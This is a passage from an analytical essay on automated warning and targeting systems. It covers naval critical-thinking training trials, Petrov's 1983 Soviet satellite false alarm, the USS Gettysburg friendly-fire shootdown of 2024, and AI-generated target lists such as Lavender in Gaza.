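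A bigger problem is that a false label can distort the quick test itself. The crew that fired on the Tornado would probably still have fired if they had used the test, because the missile symbol made the threat look familiar and delay look unacceptable. The test is better suited to a contact like the slow aircraft from Iran, which looked odd from the start and left the crew some time.

### Two trials of the training

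Cohen and colleagues ran two trials. In Newport, Rhode Island, 40 naval officers took a 90-minute version of the course, and 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed challenges in their jobs. In Monterey, California, 35 officers from several services received four hours of training over two weeks, with no control group. The Newport officers practised on paper, and the Monterey officers in a simulator.

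The researchers tested both groups in a simulator. They paused each scenario three times and asked the officers to assess a track, defend that assessment, find evidence against an assessment, suggest alternatives and say what they would do. The questions openly called for the skills that the course taught, so untrained officers also knew what the researchers wanted.

The table gives averages for each pause, except where it shows percentages.

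| Measure | Newport, untrained | Newport, trained | Monterey, before | Monterey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations of conflicting evidence | 0.40 | 0.68 (not significant) | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3 | 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Officers making contingency plans | 6% | 13% | Not analysed | Not analysed |
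| Agreement with the expert, in one of two scenarios | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% (significant at one pause) |

The clearest result was that trained officers found more evidence against an assessment in both trials, and in Newport they did so whether or not they agreed with it. In Monterey they also relied less on a track's movements and more on factors such as the enemy's goals, and an expert who did not know which answers came after training rated their arguments equally good. The officers' confidence did not fall, which matters because a course that left them unable to commit to any story would be dangerous.

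The evidence that the officers made better decisions is weaker. In each trial, accuracy improved in one scenario and did not change in the other. Accuracy meant agreement with the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. In the Newport scenario where accuracy improved, the approaching track could have been a rescue mission or an attack disguised as one. The retired officer favoured offering help, so officers who had only become more reluctant to call anything hostile would also have scored better. A fair test would need a matching scenario in which the rescue was a trick.

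The differences in what the officers said they would do were not statistically significant. The officers could not fire, manoeuvre or query a track, so the trials measured judgement during a pause rather than performance in an engagement.

The lack of a control group also makes the Monterey gains less certain, since people may improve just by taking a similar test twice. *Evaluation Of The Critical Thinking Course Of The NATO Innovation Hub*, a later trial with 85 participants, found that taking the tests twice was enough to raise scores. The Newport study had a control group and mostly weaker results, but its training was also much shorter.

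### The display and training together

For its final experiment, TADMUS combined the display with training. The full set of courses would have taken about 12 and a half hours. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the researchers chose a two-and-a-half-hour computer course on decision-making, drawing on Cohen's work, followed by team training.

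Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, report results for 96 officers in 16 teams. Eight teams had the training and the display, and eight had neither. Each team ran four 30-minute air-defence scenarios. The researchers could not assign teams to the two conditions at random, so some of the difference between the groups' results may have come from differences between the officers.

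The trained teams exchanged information better, communicated more clearly and showed more leadership. They also supported one another somewhat more, but this difference was only marginally significant.

To measure efficiency, the researchers combined each team's performance, *P*, with each member's reported workload, *W*:

*E* = (*P* − *W*) / √2.

The two officers who used the display averaged 0.20 standard deviations above the mean, while officers in the same posts without it averaged 0.32 below. The other four team members showed no such gain, averaging 0.05 below the mean with training and 0.08 above it without.

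A higher efficiency score can come from better decisions, a lighter workload or both. A team that performs one standard deviation above average with an average workload scores about 0.71, and so does a team with average performance and a workload one standard deviation below average. The scores alone therefore don't measure how much the decisions improved.

The researchers had expected trained teams to be faster and more accurate. The two groups had nearly equal efficiency scores for correct actions taken on time, and the larger difference was in correct actions taken late. Johnston and colleagues interpret this as a sign that trained teams worked more deliberately without extra strain. Working more deliberately could be an improvement when an airliner is approaching at six miles a minute, but it could be fatal if the approaching object is a missile. The statistical support is weak, because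 the overall test for an effect of timing was not significant and only a more lenient follow-up test was.

### What the Navy adopted and what later studies repeated

Parts of the work moved into other Navy projects. In 1999, Johnston and colleagues listed plans to use components of the display, along with the programme's scenarios and methods of measuring teams, in the Multi-Modal Watchstation, an experimental console for smaller crews. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced course that would bring TADMUS training aboard ships. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues also adapted their training for Army battlefield staff. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* reports that officers in that trial again showed no loss of confidence and did not become oversensitive to new information.

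These reports show that the Navy developed the ideas further, but not how many ships received them or whether crews at sea made fewer mistakes. The naval trials also did not test whether the skills lasted. The Newport officers took their final test on the day of their training, and the Monterey officers within two weeks.

The best later test of the training came from the Netherlands. Helsdingen (2008), in *Training Complex Judgment*, pointed out that earlier trials had compared trained officers with people who had received no comparable instruction or practice, so any extra practice might have produced the gains. She gave both groups the same exercises and taught critical thinking to only one. Her first study used paper scenarios with 16 Dutch air force officers, eight in each group, who had to manage weapons such as Patriot. Her second used a more realistic simulation of naval warfare.

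The trained groups did better on the test scenarios, and the benefit was greater when the problems differed more from those they had practised. The published version, *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* (Helsdingen, Bosch and colleagues, 2010), reports that the naval training improved both participants' decisions and how they reached them. This supports Cohen's central claim with a fairer comparison, although the samples were small and the tests were still exercises.

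How officers practise may matter too. *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Critical Thinking Prompts on Learning* (Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer, 2011), a laboratory study, found that prompts to think critically helped most when people practised different kinds of problem in random order and received the prompts after each attempt. The Patriot crews trained in nearly the opposite way, through rote drills.

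## The Soviet missile warning of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet control centre south-west of Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, and no missile arrived. Unlike the captain of USS Sides, who rightly doubted what another ship's crew was saying, Petrov doubted his own system.

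An attack seemed plausible that autumn. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. Three weeks before the warning, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, radar operators had been following an American spy plane and picked up the airliner instead when the two crossed paths.

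### Looking for missiles at the edge of the Earth

The alarm came from Oko, a satellite system designed to detect the infrared light of rocket exhaust. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the satellites' sensors could pick out a burning rocket motor against space, but not against the Earth's surface. The designers therefore gave the satellites elongated orbits with a high point over northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields lay near the edge of the Earth, so a rising missile soon appeared against black sky.

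This shallow view also reduced the amount of reflected sunlight that reached the sensors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the sensors had filters that let through only a narrow band of infrared in which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide glow. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight in that band, and a line of sight that skims the Earth passes through a lot of air. The air also hid a missile for about the first minute of its flight, a delay the designers accepted in return for fewer false alarms.

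Each satellite could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day. Podvig's list of launches and estimated lifetimes suggests that seven satellites were working that September, so the average number watching at any moment was

7 × 6 / 24 = 1.75.

The designers wanted the satellites' views to overlap so that sunlight would be less likely to blind all of them at once. With seven satellites, there was not much overlap.

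### Sunlight on high cloud

Oko's builders assumed that the satellites' shallow view of the Earth's edge would keep reflected sunlight faint. Forden and colleagues worked out how this assumption could have failed. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have been on a straight line between it and the sun. Any high clouds over Malmstrom would have been above much of the air that absorbs sunlight. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but in this alignment, which could occur near the autumn equinox, they could reflect it like mirrors straight at the sensor. The reflected light would then have been far brighter than the builders assumed, and the computer would have counted new launches as one cloud after another reflected it.

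They call this explanation a "guess" and support it by noting that from 1984 the Soviet Union kept a backup satellite in geostationary orbit, above a fixed point on the equator, which could see the missile fields from another direction. But Podvig reports that the Soviet Union had registered positions for such satellites in 1981 and planned to start using some of them in 1982. Because the plan was older than the false alarm, the backup satellite is weak evidence of what caused the alarm.

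In his history, Podvig attributes the warning to software that could not handle reflected sunlight, but he refers readers to a later analysis by Forden, so his account is hardly independent confirmation. Reflected sunlight is the accepted explanation and a convincing one, but the account of mirror-like clouds over Montana is still a reconstruction.

### Checks on the machine

Petrov first had to find out whether the satellite had seen a launch. In Chatham House's reconstruction, he compared the readings from other Oko satellites, and they matched the alarm. This match is hard to explain if the false alarm depended on the exact position of one satellite. Another satellite may have caught a similar reflection, or the same faulty software may have processed all the readings. In either case, the agreement was weak evidence of an attack, like the agreement between Patriot batteries that shared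 a fault.

The console also rated the alarm's reliability at 3, the highest level. This made Petrov more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that level in the conditions that night. Most operators would probably have trusted the alarm more because of the rating. Petrov was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

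He then tried to check by eye. Smaller telescopes on the satellites sent pictures to the control centre, but Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented a visual check. Failing to see a missile in a picture is evidence against a launch only if a missile would have been visible.

Ground radar offered a much better test. Radar detects the echoes of radio waves it sends out, so sunlight on a cloud can't produce the echo of a warhead. The sun can disturb radars in other ways, though. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a largely unsourced list on the website GlobalSecurity.org, describes solar radio noise interfering with Soviet warning radars in 1980 and 1982. An independent sensor can have faults, but it should be unlikely to produce the same false reading at the same time as the sensor it checks.

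Petrov later recalled that the radars had shown no sign of an attack, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The strength of that evidence depends on when he looked, because radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at up to 15 minutes for radar and perhaps 30 for satellites, so the radar screens would have been empty for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. An empty screen five minutes after the alarm was therefore no evidence either way, but after 20 minutes it would have been strong evidence that the alarm was false.

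Chatham House estimates that there were eight to 15 minutes for all the checks. The radars could therefore have provided useful evidence only at the very end of that time, if at all. If Petrov decided within the first few minutes, the lack of a radar detection should not have influenced him, although he may well have found it reassuring.

Independent sensors did expose a false alarm in the United States on 9 November 1979. Someone had loaded a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre with a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike. Forden and colleagues recount that American leaders looked at the raw data from their warning satellites, which showed no launches. In 1995, Russian radars misidentified a Norwegian research rocket as a submarine-launched American Trident missile. Russian satellites monitoring the missile fields in the United States could show that nothing had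 taken off from there.

Petrov's other reason for doubting the system was its poor record. Podvig reports that only seven of the first 13 Oko satellites worked for more than 100 days, and that by 1983 self-destruct charges had destroyed 11 of 31. The system had been on full duty only since 1982 and still had software problems. The software problems were a better reason for doubt than the lost satellites, because a dead satellite misses real launches but doesn't report false ones. General distrust of a system also gives an operator as much reason to doubt a true alarm as a false one.

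### Five missiles

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was based on his briefings, not on the sensors. He had been told many times that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. According to Chatham House, he also doubted that an attack would come from a single base. He was comparing the report with a threat profile, much as the Patriot computer compared the Tornado's descent with that of an anti-radiation missile. Such a comparison shows whether a report looks like the expected attack, but not whether the missiles exist.

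The expectation was sensible, since a country that opened a nuclear war with five missiles would leave its enemy with nearly all its weapons. The planners of the Soviet warning system had reasoned the same way. Podvig explains that the system had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and did not have to detect isolated launches. But Petrov's profile and the system's main requirement therefore depended on the same belief about American plans.

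That belief could have been wrong. Forden and colleagues point out that in 1995 a lone Trident could have been the first shot of a larger attack, with its warheads exploding at high altitude to blind Russian radars. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s also feared a strike meant to kill them before they could respond, which might not have required many missiles. Five missiles from Montana would have been poorly suited to such a strike, because they would have taken about half an hour to arrive. But five real missiles could also have come from an accidental or unauthorised launch, or the satellite could have missed most of a larger salvo. Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss the warning in all of these cases.

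Invented numbers can show how much depended on this belief. Suppose that Petrov started with even odds between an attack and a fault, and that half of all faults would produce only a handful of reported launches. If one attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, the report of five makes a fault 50 times as likely as an attack. If one attack in four would begin that way, a fault is only twice as likely, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the missiles are real. Petrov could not learn from his console which figure was closer to the truth.

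The same argument can also lead an operator to accept a false alarm. The American training tape of 1979 showed the kind of massive attack both sides expected, so an officer who judged the warning by the number of missiles would have believed it. If more clouds had reflected sunlight toward the satellite in 1983, Petrov might have seen dozens of launches and lost his main reason for doubt.

If he had wrongly dismissed five real missiles, the radars should still have detected them later. He would have lost up to half the warning time, which is serious but leaves some chance to correct the mistake. He could risk relying on a doubtful assumption partly because the radars would test it.

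### What other evidence supports Petrov's account

Petrov is not the only source for the false alarm or for Oko's poor record. The Soviet authorities kept the alarm secret until the 1990s, when Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, mentioned it in his memoirs. A semi-official Russian history also mentions it, but dates it to July 1983. Podvig cites Votintsev for Oko's satellite failures and software problems.

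Petrov's account of how he reached his decision has much less support. Chatham House based its reconstruction mainly on interviews he gave years later, when he knew the alarm had been false. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown could compare the crew's memories with the ship's tapes, but historians have no such public record from Serpukhov-15. Petrov may have remembered his doubts as clearer than they were, or added reasons that occurred to him afterwards.

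Petrov said he was "only 50/50" when he had to decide, according to The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*. This makes him more believable, since someone inventing a heroic story would probably have claimed to be more certain. But it is hard to reconcile with the reasons usually given for his decision, which together would seem to make a false alarm much more likely than an attack. Chatham House also reports that he followed a gut feeling, so even he may not have known which reason decided the matter.

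Accounts also differ on what Petrov did next. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", while Chatham House describes him reporting a false alarm to his superiors. If his superiors had already received the computer's warning and he said nothing, they would have had no report from him contradicting it.

### How much his report could have decided

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Forden and colleagues think the computer may have sent its warnings to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, however, reports that the satellite data reached the warning system's command post but did not set off a wider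 alert. Both versions could be true if the General Staff heard about the satellite data informally before anyone had confirmed an attack.

Even a confirmed warning might not have led to a launch. Chatham House believes that Soviet policy was to launch under attack rather than on warning. It says a confirmed alarm could have led to a "preliminary command", preparing the forces to receive a launch order. Podvig also concludes that early warning played a rather limited role in Soviet nuclear operations. However, Chatham House also writes that the false alarm could "very easily" have ended in nuclear war, which doesn't fit well with its own description of the policy. Forden and colleagues consider the launch arrangements at the time unclear. The popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence.

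His report could still have greatly affected how his superiors judged the alarm. To illustrate with invented figures, if three higher levels of command had each had a 90% chance of recognising the alarm as false, independently of the others, it would have got past all three once in 1,000 times. But senior officers knew less about the satellites than the duty officer did, and they might have trusted his confirmation. If that had cut each level's chance of catching the error to 50%, the alarm would have got past all three one time in eight. This would probably have led to a preliminary command rather than a launch.

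Soviet engineers later changed the system's hardware and software to filter out rare reflections, according to Forden and colleagues. A geostationary satellite added in 1984 also let operators check an alarm against a second view within minutes instead of waiting for the radars. This satellite was also vulnerable to reflected sunlight, as Podvig notes, but it viewed the missile fields from a different direction and was unlikely to be dazzled at the same moment. Because it had the same basic design as the other satellites, it gave less protection against a fault that they all shared.

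## USS Gettysburg and the friendly-fire losses of 2024 to 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It then fired at a second F/A-18 and missed. Both men in the first jet ejected and survived. The Gettysburg's Aegis system was far more modern than the one the Vincennes had in 1988, and TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes its "deep networking" with other sensors. But parts of that network had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch thought those parts were working.

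A year later the Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation that Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of it.

### Two missiles at returning jets

The Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the Truman's strike group, the carrier and its escorts. A few hours before the shootdown, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

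As the defending jets came back to land, the watch in the Gettysburg's control room was changing, and the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship's IFF system and the radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that monitors the sky for the group, both malfunctioned. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the control room team took them for cruise missiles.

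The ship fired its first missile at about 11:25 pm Greenwich time. The jet's crew watched it climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. The ship fired at the second jet 92 seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), and nearly fired at a third before someone on board yelled "abort".

Accounts of the second missile differ. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, which would mean that someone aboard had recognised the mistake within seconds. The jet's crew said they saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. What they described could have happened with or without a late command from the ship.

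### Missing replies and missing positions

The Gettysburg had two main ways to learn that a jet was friendly. One was Mode 5 IFF, the encrypted successor to the Mode 4 that failed to protect the Tornado. The other was Link 16, a data link on which friendly ships and aircraft report their identities and positions.

Both were unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on "stale" IFF displays, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to match with the group's shared radar tracks. Link 16 went down at about 6 pm that evening and came back just after 9 pm, more than two hours before the launch. With the link back, the remaining problem may have been harder to notice than a full outage, because a link that loses some of its messages just shows fewer friendly aircraft.

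Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered an explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* months before the Navy released its report. Citing unnamed sources, he wrote that one part of the Aegis software was delaying three kinds of message: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports identifying aircraft by their radar emissions. He said nobody had told the crew about these faults. He also said that another system, which pools radar data from several ships and aircraft, was down and that the crew had not reported it.

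Eyer seems to have been right about much of this. The investigators listed IFF and the Link 16 position reports among the deficiencies, and a Navy official later confirmed a software fault affecting IFF. Eyer also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, which would mean that part of the problem was outside the ship.

If his software explanation is right, three safeguards that seemed separate depended on one program and could fail together, as Patriot batteries could share an error.

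The last safeguard before launch also depended on the jet's reply getting through. Eyer writes that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before firing and blocks the shot if the target replies correctly. If a jet's reply gets stuck, Aegis can't distinguish the jet from a target that never replied. Designers could hardly make Aegis block every launch when no reply arrives, because enemy missiles don't reply either.

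Faulty equipment explains this part of the case better than design assumptions unsuited to the Red Sea. The Gettysburg's IFF did not work as its builders intended and would have been dangerous even in a peacetime exercise, whereas Patriot's broad missile criteria worked as written but were wrong for Iraq. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but its own list of malfunctions seems to contradict this.

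Faulty equipment alone cannot explain the launch. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and that more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. If many of them had the same fault but did not shoot down a friendly jet, something else must also have gone wrong on the Gettysburg.

### What the watch knew about the faults

Several crew members told investigators that IFF failed frequently. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just taken over that night did not know it was malfunctioning. Others had been on duty for more than nine hours, so the change of watch may have replaced only part of the team, and someone in the room may have known.

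Early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg work with other units, according to Business Insider. Testers had similarly seen misclassifications in Patriot before 2003. In both cases, people elsewhere knew about a weakness that the operators needed to know about.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025) cites an unnamed account in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. If this poorly sourced figure is right, the systems failed about every two hours, and a crew would need to recheck them several times during each watch. They could query an aircraft they had already identified, such as their own helicopter. But a single good reply would be weak evidence that the system would identify the next jet correctly, because one test might miss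 an intermittent fault.

### The belief that every jet had landed

Observers on the Gettysburg believed that the carrier had recovered all friendly aircraft. This mistake was probably as important as the IFF failure. By the formula used for the Patriot batteries, if no friendly aircraft are flying, every missile alarm is real, however bad the IFF is, so a crew that believes all its own jets are on deck has no reason to worry about missing IFF replies.

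The strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The Gettysburg then treated three friendly jets as missiles. By this incomplete count, three of the five targets treated as cruise missiles were American aircraft.

Recent events had given the strike group reason to expect more attacks. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and that the strike group had just spent several hours defending itself. Some people were also unsure whether the attack had ended.

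Eyer describes how the jet may have lost its identification as friendly. At least one operator on the Gettysburg received a correct Mode 5 reply from it. The crew then reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it a "Vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming hostile missile. A low-flying missile also appears suddenly on radar, as it comes over the horizon. Checking whether the ship's radar had been covering that part of the sky a few minutes earlier would have helped to tell the two apart.

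By Eyer's account, escorts were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly" while the group was under attack. This rule is reasonable if friendly aircraft can prove they are friendly, but it put the group's own jets in danger once IFF and Link 16 became unreliable. This is the strongest evidence in the case that people carried a design assumption into conditions where it failed, although the change was in the ship's own equipment rather than in the enemy or the place.

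The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the crew concluded that they were missiles. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Aegis itself classified them that way. The investigators still criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The crew treated the lack of a friendly symbol as evidence that no friendly aircraft was there, which is a less familiar kind of automation bias than following a system's recommendation.

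### People who knew the jets were friendly

Despite the faults, the investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent it.

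The strike group's legal officer noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, where the group had been tracking a supposed cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have stopped the engagement on the admiral's behalf, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. These warnings came too late to save the first jet. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, and the investigators thought the admiral should have stepped in before that launch.

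Eyer's sources describe two earlier chances to catch the mistake. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for people to hear. On the Gettysburg, an operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report got stuck in the software, so he may have thought he had warned the captain when he had not.

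The Navy calls what was missing "forceful backup", which means challenging a decision until the person in charge responds. The shout of "abort" that saved the third jet was an example, and it was the only warning that night that did not depend on a radio or a computer.

### Two days of joint training instead of ten

The strike group had planned a ten-day exercise at sea before the deployment. The Navy cut it to two days because it had too few oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea. A strike group official told investigators that with more time they could have found what did not work and tried something else. Instead, they had to tick off each item and go on to the next.

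The Gettysburg and the Truman then spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Its crew did not help plan the strikes of 21 December, and many in its control room did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the jets would return. The group had not fully approved its air-defence plan or sent it to every unit involved.

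Poor training helps explain why the crew did not know which jets were still in the air and why so few people spoke up, though it cannot have caused the missing IFF replies. The training problem partly supports the view that a design assumption failed, because a strike group's defences depend on crews who know one another's plans, and the Navy sent this group into combat with little chance to learn them.

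Eight more days of exercises would probably have revealed some of the IFF and Link 16 problems. Knowing about them might not have been enough, since the Navy found serious degradation early in the deployment and the ship still went into combat with it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's public summary, attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so the shootdown looks more like a purely human failure than it does in the investigation.

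### Repairs and retraining

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF software problem. An official said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog, which suggests it had not finished. The Navy's surface-warfare training organisation had started 15 initiatives, and a new Office of Warfighting Advantage was to bring lessons from accidents into training. Hakimzadeh also advised sending his report to dozens of units.

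Hodges left the Gettysburg in January 2025. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) shows that he had taken command in February 2023, and The Washington Times describes his two-year tour as standard, although some accounts present his departure as a consequence of the shootdown. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has not published names or penalties.

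Officials described the money and the new training but gave no results, and a senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything. A useful test would put a crew with the corrected software through a missile attack while friendly jets were returning, some of them with failed IFF, and count both the friendly jets it fired on and the missiles it missed. The lack of another shootdown would be weak evidence that the fixes worked. The Gettysburg shootdown was one case in about 14 months of fighting. If that reflects the true rate, there would be about a 40% chance of a year without another even if the Navy had fixed nothing.

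### The losses over Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz

On 2 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026), published that day before detailed information was available, called the losses "eerily similar" to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A person, a missing flight plan or a failed IFF set could equally have been responsible, so the resemblance does not show that an automated system misidentified the jets.

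On 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. He was in good condition afterwards. Two days later, US Central Command preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Slayton (2026), *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*.

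The same day, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, argued that there was nothing friendly about friendly fire. The new term covers any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side, so Central Command's use of it does not mean that a targeting computer failed.

Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an unnamed official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16. It was still unclear whether a weapon had hit it. Frank (2026) notes in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* that the military had not identified the other aircraft or explained how the mistake happened. A full investigation was under way.

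## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran

The crew of the Gettysburg had to judge jets already flying near the ship. A newer kind of decision aid searches stored data, such as phone records, satellite images and old intelligence reports, and suggests people or buildings to attack. Its accuracy depends on whether the records are current, whether a phone still belongs to its listed owner, and whether a pattern learned from known fighters picks out other fighters and few civilians.

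No missile is on its way, so speed and distance don't limit the time for a check. The number of targets does. If *m* people each have *h* hours to check *N* targets, the average time for each target is

*t* = *m* × *h* / *N*.

If 20 officers have 100 working hours each, they can spend 50 hours on each of 40 targets, but only a little over three minutes on each of 37,000. An aid that speeds up nominations without speeding up checks therefore leaves less time for each check. Commanders can restore the time by adding staff or attacking fewer targets, options that a Patriot crew facing a missile did not have.

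### Twenty seconds for each name

Much of what the public knows about Israel's use of AI to list targets comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The ratings ran from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024), which cautioned that the officers' accounts were unverified. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

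In earlier wars, the army had singled out only senior commanders in this way, and officers could cross-check each of a few dozen names at length. Lavender's list included the lowest ranks. The officers said the army gave sweeping approval to use it and did not require anyone to check why the system had marked a person or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

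The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, because intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, or fewer than two in every 1,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people. A system can classify nearly every civilian correctly and still wrongly mark thousands of them, which is the same problem Patriot had with friendly sorties.

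The true error rate may have been higher, because the sample measured how often analysts agreed with the system under the army's own definition of a militant. One officer said that the people who trained Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers among the examples. The army also took its sample about two weeks into the war, and the rate might not have held two months later because people who flee their homes lose, share and give away their phones.

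### What a man's voice could prove

The officers listened to the target's voice on the phone to check that he was a man. The armed groups have no women in their fighting wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This tested the system's assumption about who was using the phone. It could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son.

The table compares the check with the ways the officers said the system could go wrong. The last column suggests evidence that would have tested each assumption better.

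| Assumption | How it could fail | Would checking the target's sex expose this? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone belongs to the named man | He gave it to someone else | Only if the new user was a woman | A recording of the named man's voice |
| The name belongs to the right man | Another man has the same name and nickname | No | An address or identity number |
| Fighters have a distinctive pattern of communication | Police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives have similar patterns | Only for women | The intelligence behind the rating |
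| The record is current | He has left the group | No | Recent signs of activity |
| He is at home | He left after the system located him | No | A new check just before the strike |

If a fraction *e* of the names is wrong and a fraction *f* of the wrong names are women's, removing the women leaves an error rate of

*e*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *ef*).

With an initial error rate of 10%, the check would cut it to about 5.3% if half the wrongly marked people were women, but only to 9.1% if one in ten were. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because people who share a militant's name, or whose police work gives them similar contacts, are usually men.

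Strikes could kill the wrong people even when the target was correctly identified. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes a tool called "Where's Daddy?" that the military used to determine when a target was in a particular place, often the family home. The officers told Abraham that time could pass between the alert and the bombing, and that strikes sometimes killed a family after the suspect had left. Another tool tracked phones to monitor whether people had left northern Gaza after Israel ordered them out. A phone's signal may disappear because its owner has left or only because the battery is flat.

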